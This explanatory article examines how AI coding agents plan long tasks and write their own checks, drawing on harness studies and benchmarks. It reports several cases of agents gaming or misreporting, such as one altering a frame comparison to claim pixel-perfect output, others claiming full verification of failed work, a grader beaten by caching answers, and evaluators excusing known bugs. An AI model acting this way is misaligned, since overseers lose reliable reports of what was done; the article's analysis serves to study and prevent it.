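# When AI agents write their own plans and checks for long tasks

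## What it means for an agent to write its own plan and checks

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The program around the model, called its harness, supplies the prompts and tools, controls what stays in memory, passes back error messages, and sets the rules for when to retry and when to stop. The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 63 hard command-line tasks in several harnesses, and the model Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in one harness and 19 in another.

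People now give agents jobs that last for hours or days, and an agent usually begins such a job by dividing the user's request into steps. This division is the decomposition, and its written result is the plan. Each step also needs a check, which is any test, criterion or question used to decide when the step is finished. A check that an agent writes for its own work is a self-written check. An agent that writes both the plan and the checks helps decide what it must do and how anyone will know whether it has done it.

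### Why long tasks are split

The practical reason to split up a long task is that models do worse as a session gets longer. In an engineering post on long-running applications, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that models tend to lose coherence as the context window (the text a model can take in at once) fills up, and that some start wrapping up early as they near the limit. A smaller piece of work fits into a fresh session. *OneDayAgent* (2026) presents a harness for long everyday requests, designed to address task overload, goal drift and state loss. Each subtask gives the model a local objective, while the harness keeps the original request as the overall goal. Later subtasks inherit the accumulated state of the task but not the full log of earlier actions.

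That saving creates a risk, because an agent on step six works largely from the plan's wording and a summary of steps one to five. If the plan misstates the request, the agent carries the error into later steps unless the harness also keeps the user's own words in its context.

Mistakes in early steps also affect later ones. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built 69 software projects of 5 to 15 steps each, with total time budgets of 10 to 60 hours, and had agents start each step from the code they had left after the previous one. Across nine models, the share of runs that had passed every step so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a project to 9.0% in the last. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some of that gap must come from failures clustering in hard projects and weak models. Isolating the effect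 of earlier mistakes would require runs that start each step from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

There is no fixed length at which splitting a task becomes necessary. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that performance drops sharply as tasks get longer. It also reports that agents acting in physical or simulated spaces can fail after a few actions, while web agents hold up at similar step counts. The threshold also depends on the model. Anthropic found that a newer Claude model could build an application without splitting the work into chunks, as its predecessor had needed to do.

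### Three decisions

A plan with checks requires three separate decisions: what the steps are, what counts as passing each step, and whether each step passed. These decisions are distinct from the roles that agents play. A planner writes the plan, a builder does the work, and a verifier judges it. In many harnesses, one agent holds all three roles and makes all three decisions by default.

Sometimes an agent has to write its own standard because it isn't shown the benchmark's grading criterion. This was true in every harness that Li and colleagues tested. The researchers read all 45 failures of one pairing, the model Kimi K3 in the harness openJiuwen. Thirty-five of those runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent said it had verified every specified requirement. In three of the 35, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something outside the work, such as a defect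 in its own test setup, and the grader failed exactly that item.

This harness also prompts the model to re-check every requirement before finishing. The prompt appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read closely. That seems right, because checking again with the same criterion repeats the third decision without changing the second, which is what counts as passing.

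Multi-step SWE found a similar pattern in a larger sample, though results varied between models. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. Steps with such a report still failed the hidden grader 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps, so the report was only weak evidence of success. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, the rates were 26% and 43%, so its reports were somewhat informative but not enough to rely on.

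Correct verdicts on the individual steps also don't guarantee a correct verdict on the whole task. *RegHarness* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control a robot, describes a plan that fails to find an object labelled "tomato sauce", picks a bottle instead and completes all eight steps with it. Every step passed because the harness checked each one only against that step's goal. An audit of the whole task traced the failure to the choice of object, and a second plan picked the correct one, a can.

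### Three failures on one request

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database with no downtime, no lost records and matching reports. The agent plans to export the records, import them, switch the application over and run the reports. This plan can fail in three simple ways even if every step passes.

The agent may choose an easy check, such as testing only whether the import script exits without error. A script that skips every malformed record and then finishes normally will pass, and the company loses those customers' records. Benchmark designers know about this weakness. In Multi-step SWE, one project is to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. An interpreter that ignored every failed assertion would run all ordinary test programs to the end, so Zeng and colleagues included programs that must stop with an error.

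The agent may leave a requirement out of its plan. If it omits "no downtime", the switch could take the application offline for a night without failing any check. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a study of a coding agent on business software, reports a real case in which the agent disregarded a policy that allowed it to schedule only consecutive days off, then claimed to have completed the task. The study describes the wider pattern as mistaking code-level success for task-level success.

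The agent may also redefine a step, for example by changing "reports match" to "reports run". This is harder to spot than an omission because the plan still includes a step about reports, and the agent still ticks it off. Li and colleagues found an instance in a task where the agent had to design a small game console whose video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. The agent had no reference images, so it wrote its own software model of the console and compared the two. Real fixes cut the mismatch by a factor of more than a hundred. Then, instead of removing the rest, the agent changed the comparison. It held the console's output at frame 40, advanced the software model to frame 60, and got a mismatch of zero. It spent seven more turns re-checking this way and reported pixel-perfect output. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In a different harness, the same AI model reached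 zero by fixing the remaining defect, and passed.

On one benchmark, plans that misstate the request caused relatively little of the trouble with long tasks. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 written proposals for changes to large software systems, each about 5,000 words long. The best agent completed 26.3% of the sections that called for code. Peng and colleagues divided the blame for each failed task among phases of the work. Of that agent's 80 failures, misunderstood requirements accounted for 6.9 and planning for 6.2, compared with 25.1 for failing to find all the code that needed changing and 13.8 for poor verification. The figures for requirements and planning are rough because a language model made those judgments. A bad check also does a different kind of damage from a bad edit, because it can leave errors in the work undetected.

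### Coverage and strength

Two measures describe how good a set of checks is. Coverage is the share of the requirements in the request that at least one check addresses:

coverage = requirements with at least one check ÷ all requirements

Strength is a check's ability to fail when the work is wrong. One way to estimate it is to put errors into a correct program on purpose, run the check on each faulty version, and count:

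strength ≈ faulty versions that the check rejects ÷ all faulty versions

Engineers call such deliberate errors seeded faults or mutants. In the database example, dropping "no downtime" lowers coverage, while testing only the script's exit gives the check almost no strength. A redefined step is hard to score on either measure. Someone who counts plan items will credit "reports run" to the requirement on reports, but would not do so after comparing the check with the request. An audit of a plan therefore has to go back to the user's wording.

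Two sets of tests can cover the same feature but differ in strength. In one Multi-step SWE run, the agent built a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but still got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included 2 on floats, and the hidden tests included 22. Both sets covered floats, but only the hidden set was strong enough to catch the error.

Programmers also use "coverage" to mean the share of a program's code that the tests run. This is a poor measure of how strong the tests are. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites earlier research in which code coverage did not correlate strongly with a test suite's effectiveness once suite size was held constant, but detecting mutants did correlate with detecting real faults.

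Researchers were measuring the reliability of self-written checks as early as 2023. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues had GPT-4 write a function, run it against up to six unit tests it had written itself, write a note on what had gone wrong, and try again. This raised the share of correct solutions from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The tests were much worse on MBPP, where 16.3% of the code that passed all of them was wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. (These rates don't measure strength alone, since they also depend on how much of the code was wrong to begin with, but the two starting points were nearly equal.) Of the code the tests rejected, 40% was correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. A check that rejects correct work because its expected answer is wrong, or because nobody required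 that answer, is a false oracle. Shinn and colleagues considered false oracles less harmful than false passes, since the model might recognize a bad test and keep its code, while a false pass ended the loop with a wrong answer. The tests did help on 50 hard Rust problems, where the model solved 60% in a single attempt, 68% with the full method, and 52% when it reflected and revised without any tests.

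### How a passed check can mislead

Sion and April describe three ways a builder's own tests can pass without showing that its work is right. In their setting, the builder reads a specification S and forms an interpretation of it, S′. It writes both a program and a set of tests from S′, then revises until the program passes those tests and any the user supplied.

In the first case the check becomes the thing that the builder optimizes. Passing ends the loop, so passing works as a reward. But tests sample only a small part of what a program might have to handle, and the set of programs that pass them is therefore far larger than the set that satisfies S. Nothing in the loop favors the smaller set. Zeng and colleagues ran into this when they attacked their own graders before releasing the benchmark: on a task to speed up an encryption function, a cache that simply returned stored answers for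 repeated inputs scored a 194-fold speedup, against 38-fold for the honest reference solution. Sion and April measure the effect as an evaluation gap, using held-out tests, which come from the same specification but which the builder never sees:

evaluation gap = probability of passing the visible tests − probability of passing the held-out tests

A large gap means that visible success overstates correctness. It doesn't necessarily mean that the builder exploited anything, because held-out tests can check for behavior that the specification didn't define.

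A shared misreading can occur even when the agent is under no pressure to pass the tests. If S′ differs from S, the program and the tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. In one Multi-step SWE run, an agent building a mail server wrote a test that put a command's arguments in the wrong order, then reversed the order in its code to satisfy the test. The published standard for that command was in its workspace. Sion and April argue that assigning the tests to another agent reduces this danger only if that agent does not pick up the same reading from the builder's code, notes or tests. Even then, two copies of one model share training data and may tend to interpret a specification in the same way. Zeng and colleagues found that successful runs differed from failed runs of the same steps mainly in what the agents checked their work against. On a task involving encrypted connections,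 for instance, a successful agent ran an established conformance suite and fixed the bugs it exposed, while an agent that failed had tested only against a single existing program.

In the last case, the builder reads the specification correctly and may implement it correctly, but tests only the behaviors it thought of. The rest of the program is untested, so a later change can break it without failing any test. This was the only one of the three cases that Sion and April saw in their experiment with a separate verifier.

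Of these, only optimizing the check is gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its example, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead, because that also earned the reward. A builder that misreads the request, or forgets to test part of it, gains nothing from the error and would make it even without a reward.

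In practice, it is hard to tell from the outside whether an agent gamed its checks or merely checked its work poorly. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, assigns each failed run to a single category. It counts modifying the filter that selects which tests run as reward hacking, but modifying tests in a way that hides a bug as poor self-verification. A run that fits both categories is labeled reward hacking when there is concrete evidence of cheating, so gaming that leaves no such evidence can be labeled poor self-verification. In the game-console run, shifting one video signal by twenty frames could have been a sincere correction for a start-up delay or the quickest way to get a zero, and the final report would read the same either way. Held-out tests would not settle the question, because the work fails them in both cases. Work by a builder that merely tested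 too little may well pass them, and the gap in its testing shows up only when someone deliberately introduces a fault and the builder's tests still pass.

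## Anthropic's app-building agents, from a fixed task list to a negotiated definition of done

Anthropic has published two harnesses in which its Claude models build whole web applications over many hours. In the November 2025 harness, the first session writes a long list of required features, and later sessions are instructed not to change its wording. In the March 2026 harness, the agent that builds a piece of the application must first agree with another agent on how to test that piece. Both designs define what counts as finished before the code being tested is written.

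### A list of 200 failing features

A large project doesn't fit into one session, and an agent starts each new session with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes running Claude Opus 4.5 through a series of such sessions with only a short prompt, such as a request to clone the claude.ai chat site. Often the agent attempted the entire application at once and ran out of context with a feature half built, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, once some features worked, the agent would start a new session, see the progress and declare the job done.

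Anthropic's remedy is a first session run by what it calls the initializer agent. This agent writes a script that starts the application, a progress log, a first saved version of the code, and a file that expands the user's prompt into a list of features. For the claude.ai clone, the file listed more than 200 features. Each entry has a category, a one-line description, a series of test steps, and a field called "passes" that starts as false. The entry for the "New Chat" button, for instance, has five steps: open the main page, click the button, and check that a new conversation exists, that the welcome screen appears, and that the sidebar lists the conversation.

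Every later session follows the same routine. The agent reads the log, picks the most important feature that still fails, starts the application, and tests a basic function, such as sending a chat message, in case the last session broke it. Then it builds the chosen feature, tests it, saves the code and sets "passes" to true. According to *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, ZhiKe AI's summary of Anthropic's post, the agent may edit only that field. The prompt states that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests" (ZenML, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, 2025).

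So the initializer decides what the steps are and what counts as passing, and the coding sessions decide only whether each step has passed. As ZenML notes, the two agents are the same system with different prompts, so the separation is mostly one of time. It still helps, because an initializer writes the tests before any work has stalled and has no reason to make them easier. The agent that built the game console changed its comparison only after long work on the real defect had failed to remove all of it. A later coding session may have a similar reason to weaken a test, but its instructions forbid the edit.

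### What the list prevents and what it misses

The list works best against early claims of completion. If an agent opens the file and finds 140 features still marked false, it can judge the state of the project from that count instead of from how finished the code looks.

The protection against edited criteria is weaker, because the ban is only an instruction. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a rigid data format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite it than a file of ordinary text with headings. But Prabaker and Wilson (2026), who worked on these harnesses in Anthropic's Applied AI team, point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format itself doesn't stop a destructive edit. A tool called Bernstein uses software rather than a prompt to protect its criteria. Bernstein's *Feature contract* describes a similar list in which an agent can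 mark a feature as passing only if the check named in the feature's entry runs and succeeds. A stored fingerprint of the file reveals any entry that an agent adds, removes or weakens. However, these safeguards also protect badly written entries.

A missing feature is harder to deal with, because nothing in the list can reveal it. If the initializer never writes an entry for deleting a conversation, the project can end with every feature passing and no way to delete one. A long list doesn't guarantee good coverage either. *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, by ZengLeiPro, reproduces the instructions for Anthropic's demonstration code, in which the prompt sets the number of features at 200 and users who want a quicker run can lower it to between 20 and 50. The same request would then produce a list at most a quarter as long, and finishing it would look just as complete. The demonstration does start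 from a specification file that the user can edit, so a person can at least check the list against it.

An entry can also be wrong. Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that an initializer listing hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. A lock that prevents those sessions from tampering with the list also prevents them from correcting it.

The agent that builds a feature also sets its "passes" field, and in Anthropic's runs it often did so too early. Claude would run unit tests, or send the server a request from the command line, and mark the feature as complete even though it didn't work for someone using the site. Anthropic had to tell Claude explicitly to test in a browser, using an automation tool called Puppeteer, and this helped a great deal. But Claude couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts through Puppeteer, and features that relied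 on those alerts stayed buggier than the rest.

Anthropic gave no figures for any of this. ZenML points out several gaps, including completion rates, bug rates and a comparison with a simpler baseline. Anthropic also left open whether a separate testing agent would do better than one agent doing everything, and it took up that idea in the later harness.

### Agreeing on the test first

The second harness grew out of a problem with self-assessment. Anthropic reports that when Claude was asked to evaluate its own work, it tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test gives a plain yes or no. The engineer who built the harness therefore gave the judging to a second agent. This doesn't remove the leniency, because the judge is also a language model, but the engineer says it is much easier to make a separate judge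 skeptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

In early trials on single web pages, the engineer wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and gave them to both the builder and the judge. Even before the judge had sent back any criticism, the builder's first page was better than what it produced without the criteria, so they were acting as instructions as well as tests. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria also pushed the designs toward one particular look. The judge's scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds of revision, but the engineer regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. The judge matched the engineer's taste only roughly, even though it had been given scored examples meant to align the two.

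For whole applications, the harness has three agents. A planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A builder, which Anthropic calls the generator, builds the specified features one at a time, in blocks of work called sprints. An evaluator acts as the verifier. It uses the running application through a browser, as a customer would, and checks the server and the database. It grades each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the minimum, the sprint fails and the builder gets a list of what went wrong.

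The engineer told the planner to stay out of technical detail, because a wrong technical decision at the start would affect everything built on it. The resulting specification is too general to test. A requirement that users can edit levels, for instance, doesn't specify whether an edited level must persist after a reload. The sprint contract adds the missing detail. Before each sprint, the builder describes in a file what it will build and how to verify it. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases in the proposal. The two exchange files until they agree, and the builder writes no code before then.

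Here the builder drafts its own criteria, whereas the feature list gave the coding sessions no say in them. In return, the evaluator can reject any criterion, and the two agents write the criteria knowing what the application already contains. Writing them this late also creates a risk, because a builder that struggled with something in one sprint could propose an easier version of it in the next, and only the evaluator could stop it.

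The evaluator works in its own context and doesn't receive the record of the builder's reasoning. The team tried sharing that record but went back to a structured handoff because, according to Prabaker and Wilson, the builder's mistaken confidence can carry over to the evaluator. Both agents repeatedly receive the planner's specification, so if the planner misreads the user, the contract they negotiate can be excellent and still describe the wrong product.

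### The game maker

In the best-known test of this harness, the engineer gave a one-sentence prompt once to Claude Opus 4.5 working alone and once to the same model in the three-agent harness. The prompt was for a program for making retro 2D games, with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images of characters and objects), behaviors for the characters, and a mode for playing the result.

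The planner turned the sentence into 16 features spread over ten sprints. The contracts were detailed. The one for sprint 3, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. Prabaker and Wilson report that the run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times the cost of the agent working alone.

The lone agent's program looked reasonable until the engineer tried to play a game. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the keyboard, because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. Nothing in the interface showed this. The harness produced a working game with some flaws: the character could overlap a platform it had jumped onto, and one level had a wall too high to get past. During development, the evaluator had caught an error in the delete key and a mistake in the order of the server's address rules. The second had passed the unit tests and could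 have failed in real use.

The comparison can't show whether the contracts made the difference. The harness run also had a planner, sprints, an outside judge, a guide to visual design and 20 times the money. There was only one run of each kind, and the person comparing them had built the harness. The same $200 would have paid for about twenty attempts by the lone agent, or for a few in which it was told to play the game before reporting success. That instruction might have helped a lot, since anybody would notice the decisive bug within seconds of pressing an arrow key.

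The planner also expanded the user's request. The user's sentence named four things, and the specification added twelve more features, including sprite animation, sound effects and music, an AI assistant for designing levels, and a way to export games with links for sharing. The engineer had told the planner to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features. The additions don't improve coverage of the user's request, but they take time and money, and a sprint could fail because of music the user hadn't asked for. They may be welcome in an open-ended demonstration, but the company moving its customer records would have less use for a planner that added a redesign of its reports.

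### An evaluator that excused what it found

The evaluator didn't work well in early runs. The engineer watched it identify real problems, then explain them away and approve the work. It also tested the obvious path through a feature but not unusual cases, so subtler bugs got through.

Superficial testing is a weakness in the check, and a contract that lists edge cases can reduce it. Excusing a known bug is a failure in the verdict, which a more detailed contract wouldn't necessarily fix because the evaluator already had the evidence it needed. Prabaker and Wilson add that early evaluators would find bugs and put them off instead of requiring a fix, which amounts to the same failure.

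The engineer corrected this by hand, reading the evaluator's logs, finding where its judgment differed from the engineer's, and changing its prompt to address those differences. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds. Prabaker and Wilson insist on reading the whole record of a run for this purpose, since a summary can include the symptom but omit the observation that made a wrong action seem sensible to the agent. Even after the tuning, the evaluator missed small layout faults, awkward interactions and bugs deep inside features.

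A good part of the improvement therefore came from the engineer, who set the stricter standard that the separate evaluator applied. That limits how far the improvement carries over to other work. Prabaker and Wilson hope to capture weaknesses that recur across projects, such as a tendency toward generic designs, but they say that an existing product needs an evaluator that accounts for its conventions, and that the full harness mainly suits new applications.

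Nobody has published a measurement of how strict the tuned evaluator is. The only test was whether its judgments agreed with the engineer's. Researchers could plant bugs in a finished sprint and count how many the evaluator misses and how many it detects but excuses. They could also give it sprints with no bugs and count the false alarms. Prompting a model to be harsh might easily produce more false alarms, and a builder that acted on them would waste time repairing code that already worked.

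### Removing parts

The game-maker harness was slow and expensive, so the engineer tried to simplify it. The engineer first cut many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which part had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time to see its effect. The model also changed partway through, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

The reasoning was that each part of a harness makes up for something the model can't do, and models improve. One part had already gone. Anthropic's earlier harness gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fresh session at intervals to stop it wrapping up early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that with Opus 4.5 this tendency disappeared and the resets became "dead weight". (In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson place the change one model later, at Opus 4.6, which gives an idea of how informal this evidence is.)

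With Opus 4.6, which could stay coherent through a longer job, the engineer removed the sprints. The builder now worked on the whole specification in one continuous session, and the evaluator examined the application only at the end. Removing the sprints also removed the contracts written for each one, so within months the harness had lost its most distinctive feature, agreement on the tests before each piece of code. Nobody tested whether the contracts had been useful apart from the sprints.

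Anthropic kept the planner. Without it, the builder started work from the raw prompt without first writing a specification, and produced an application with fewer features. Anthropic counts this as attempting too little. That is fair if the goal is a rich product, but it compares the application with what the planner would have specified, so it doesn't show whether the builder skipped anything in the prompt.

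The evaluator also stayed, in a smaller role. The engineer found it an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle reliably by itself, but it still caught important problems on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. Newer models can presumably handle harder tasks alone, but Claude Opus 5.5's false completion reports in Multi-step SWE suggest that a separate evaluator is still useful.

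The simplified harness then built a digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing music, from a one-line prompt. The run took about 4 hours and cost $124. The builder worked coherently for more than two hours and tested its own work before handing it to the evaluator. The evaluator praised the design but failed the application for missing features. Users couldn't move clips of sound along the timeline, and the synthesizer had no knobs, the drum machine no pads, and the effects no graphical editors. After a round of fixes, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything from the microphone. Users still couldn't split a clip or resize one by dragging its edge.

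A builder could tick off every one of these in its own plan, since there is a record button, it responds to a click, and the timeline shows clips. The easy check is whether a feature appears on the screen, and a builder with a long list of features to finish in one session has many chances to settle for that. This run is better evidence for a separate evaluator than the game maker is, because the builder had already planned well and tested its work, and the evaluator still found the gaps. But it is only one run, and there is no count of what the builder would have found by reviewing its own work a second time.

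The evaluator was also limited, because Claude could set the tempo, write a melody and build a drum track but couldn't hear the result. Prabaker and Wilson report that the people who listened thought the application was well developed but the music was poor.

### A controlled test of planning

All of this evidence comes from people adjusting their own harness and looking at the results. Prabaker and Wilson themselves say that the evaluator's scores are not very comparable across products or runs. Measuring what planning contributes requires running the same model on the same tasks with only the plan removed. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns planning off in eight of its 176 matched settings, one for each combination of four models and two benchmarks. Most of the 176 settings vary how the harness manages the context window as it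 fills.

The plan in this study is a list that the agent writes for itself. With planning on, the system prompt explains how to keep a plan, a reminder prompts the agent to write one before doing anything else, and a tool lets the agent update it. The harness shows the current plan to the model on every turn. With planning off, all of these are removed and nothing else changes. The study tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one model from the French company Mistral. The tasks were 500 reported bugs and requests from real Python projects (SWE-bench Verified) and 89 command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2.1), all graded by the benchmarks' own tests. The table gives Fan and colleagues' results, first without planning and then with it.

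| Model | SWE-bench Verified, solved | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1, solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

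Planning nearly doubled the weakest model's success rate on SWE-bench, the only statistically significant difference in the solved columns. The other three models did about as well without planning. On Terminal-Bench, the gap for the largest Nemotron model is a single task.

The run records suggest that the weak model gained mostly because the plan kept it from stopping early. Without a plan, its typical SWE-bench run lasted 5 turns, and 69% of its runs ended before it had changed any code. With a plan, the typical run lasted 40 turns, and 28% ended before any code change. It is unclear whether the plan's content mattered, since a standing reminder that work remained might have had the same effect.

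Planning shortened runs for the two strongest models. The typical SWE-bench run fell from 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral's, and most of the turns that disappeared were checks made after the code had changed. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant, and on these benchmarks they are probably right, because the success rates hardly moved. But agents seem to treat completing their own plan as permission to stop. That saves money when the plan matches the request, but if the plan omits something, the extra checks may have been the last chance to catch it.

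These results don't show that Anthropic's planner was useless. Fan and colleagues tested a running to-do list kept by the same agent that did the work, and they say their result doesn't cover planning as a way of reasoning. A model can still think ahead without the tool. Their setup had no separate planner, sprint contract or evaluator. Their tasks also came with a definite problem to solve and fixed tests to pass, so there was nothing to gain from expanding the request. Anthropic's planner did expand the request, and this changed which application the builder tried to make. On a benchmark of bug fixes, an agent couldn't score higher by doing this and might well score lower.

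The study's strongest results are around 69% on SWE-bench, so it also provides little evidence about how today's best models behave over a job of several hours. Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once per task, and a single run can mislead. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three complete coding harnesses across seven models and found that none led consistently. In one comparison, a second run on its own would have looked like a real difference between harnesses. If that can happen on a benchmark with many tasks, comparing one game maker with another provides very weak evidence.

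A fair test of Anthropic's design would need many short requests, each with a list of requirements that a person wrote beforehand and kept from all three agents. Without that list, the comparison favors whichever harness builds more. A harness whose planner turned four requested features into sixteen would look better than one that delivered only the four, even if one of the requested features didn't work in the larger app.

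## Parallel agents that pick their own next task

A requirement can be in the plan, with a good check attached, and still go undone because no agent starts on it. A single agent working through a list, such as Anthropic's file of failing features, eventually runs out of easier items. When dozens of agents share a project and each picks its own next task, all of them can stay busy while none of them works on the hard part. This can happen even when somebody else wrote the checks, because choosing what to work on is separate from deciding what counts as passing.

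### Cursor's agents without a leader

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Wilson Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), describes the company's attempts to have many agents build one large program. At first every agent had the same role. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task, and updated the file. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

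Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that an agent's update fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but Lin reports that with no hierarchy the agents "became risk-averse", avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for building something from end to end, and work went on for long periods without progress. Lin gives no count of the tasks that agents avoided, so the finding is based on an engineer's interpretation of the runs.

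To address this, Cursor gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each took one task and stayed on it until it was done, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems. The agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code.

The change took several attempts, which Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer post from February 2026. In one version, a single lead agent planned the work, handed out tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and judged whether the project was finished. It would not create more than a few narrow tasks, did work itself and declared the project finished too early. Lin thinks it had too many jobs. In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and can hand responsibility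 for part of it to a subplanner. Workers still choose their own tasks, and the planner doesn't know which worker has which, but the tasks are now specific ones that another agent has written.

The wording of the planner's instructions also mattered. Planners produced only a few tasks when told to "generate many tasks", but made much more ambitious plans when asked for 20 to 100.

Planners didn't stop agents from putting off hard parts. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explains that agents had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because their engine for it was unfinished. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, so it wouldn't have to wait for the agents writing a new one, and planned to replace it later. Agents also used an outside library for parts of page layout, although the browser was supposed to be built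 from scratch. Lin blames the instructions, which hadn't said what the agents had to write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem.

Separate roles did not guarantee orderly work either. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Lin compares the browser project's harness with a newer one on rebuilding the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old harness produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, along with three separate packages for the same database language. Planners had duplicated work because they were unaware of one another. The newer harness, among many other changes, required planners to make sure that no two of them decided the same question. It had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Cursor graded both harnesses on a large held-out test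 suite. After four hours, the new one scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every configuration of the new harness eventually reached 100%.

### A compiler whose tests supplied the tasks

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used no planner. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a compiler, a program that turns code written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Carlini prompted each agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work and figure out what to do next. The agent usually picked the "next most obvious" problem.

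To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the system that combined their changes, rejected the second claim, and the second agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file.

Carlini supplied the tests. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build existing open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. He warns that the verifier must be nearly perfect, because otherwise "Claude will solve the wrong problem". Late in the project, agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic tests that enforced the existing behavior more strictly.

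These tests also helped divide the work among the agents. While hundreds of them failed independently, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was in effect a single huge test. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini divided the work again by changing the check. He compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug.

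The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. It produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The compiler can't replace a real one yet. Its assembler and linker, which perform the last steps in producing a program, were still buggy, and its output runs less efficiently than what GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. It also can't make the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors small enough. That code came to more than 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part.

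The compiler's design had a weakness despite good tests. Chris Lattner, who had built a widely used C compiler himself, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found choices that seemed aimed at passing tests instead of building general methods, and concluded that the compiler wouldn't generalize well beyond its test suite. Agents that take failing tests as their task list have little reason to work on anything the tests don't measure. Carlini assigned some of that work by hand, for example by having one agent remove duplicate code and another critique the overall design.

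### A manager, eight coders and an unchecked whole

Cursor and Carlini each describe a project, with no comparison group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments on a related problem. A manager agent divided the job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder, so the coders didn't choose their own subtasks. The researchers compared this team with a single agent running the same model, across five Claude models and about 30 runs per setup.

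In one task, agents had to build a program that decides whether to treat or discharge hospital patients who may have sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

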